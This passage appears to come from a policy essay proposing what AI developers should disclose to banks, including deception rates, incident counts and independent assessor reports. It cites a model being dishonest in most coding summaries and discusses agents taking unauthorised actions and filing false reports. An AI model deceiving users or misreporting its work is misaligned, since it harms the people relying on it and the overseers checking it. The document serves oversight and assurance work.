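Item 6 would have applied in August 2026, when Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk. The developer should write "not tested" or "withheld" for any result it can't supply. Each bank should decide for itself whether to adopt the list and how to treat a refusal, to reduce the risk of a boycott claim.

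The requirement should cause developers little questionnaire fatigue, because they can publish almost everything once for all their customers. The burden on the bank is a bigger concern. If it uses models from three developers that each release five versions a year, it will receive 15 sets of misbehaviour rates. The bank can limit this work by studying only the sets that meet a simple trigger, such as a rate above 1% or twice the previous one. Item 4 is mainly yearly because an assessor couldn't investigate all 15 versions in depth.

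Vague answers would be harder to give than on the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, where no vendor got the top score for reporting performance. "Extensive testing found no significant deception" fails item 1 because it contains no counts. A developer could still report no deception in 1,000 very easy tasks, but the older model's score guards against this. In Anthropic's test of coding summaries, Sonnet 4.6 was dishonest 65.2% of the time, so a low score for a newer model is informative. If both models had scored zero, the test might be too easy. "Incident" also needs a definition, which should cover any unauthorised action by an agent that affects a real person or an outside system, even during a test.

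Confidentiality causes the most trouble for items 3 and 4, which depend on material that competitors or attackers could use. If the assessor publishes only its conclusions, readers need to know whether the developer removed anything important. METR's report on OpenAI begins by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The contract should require the same statement from every assessor. If a developer won't let any assessor examine the model's internals, the bank should record item 3 as "withheld" and have a person check the agent's work wherever a false report would cause significant harm.
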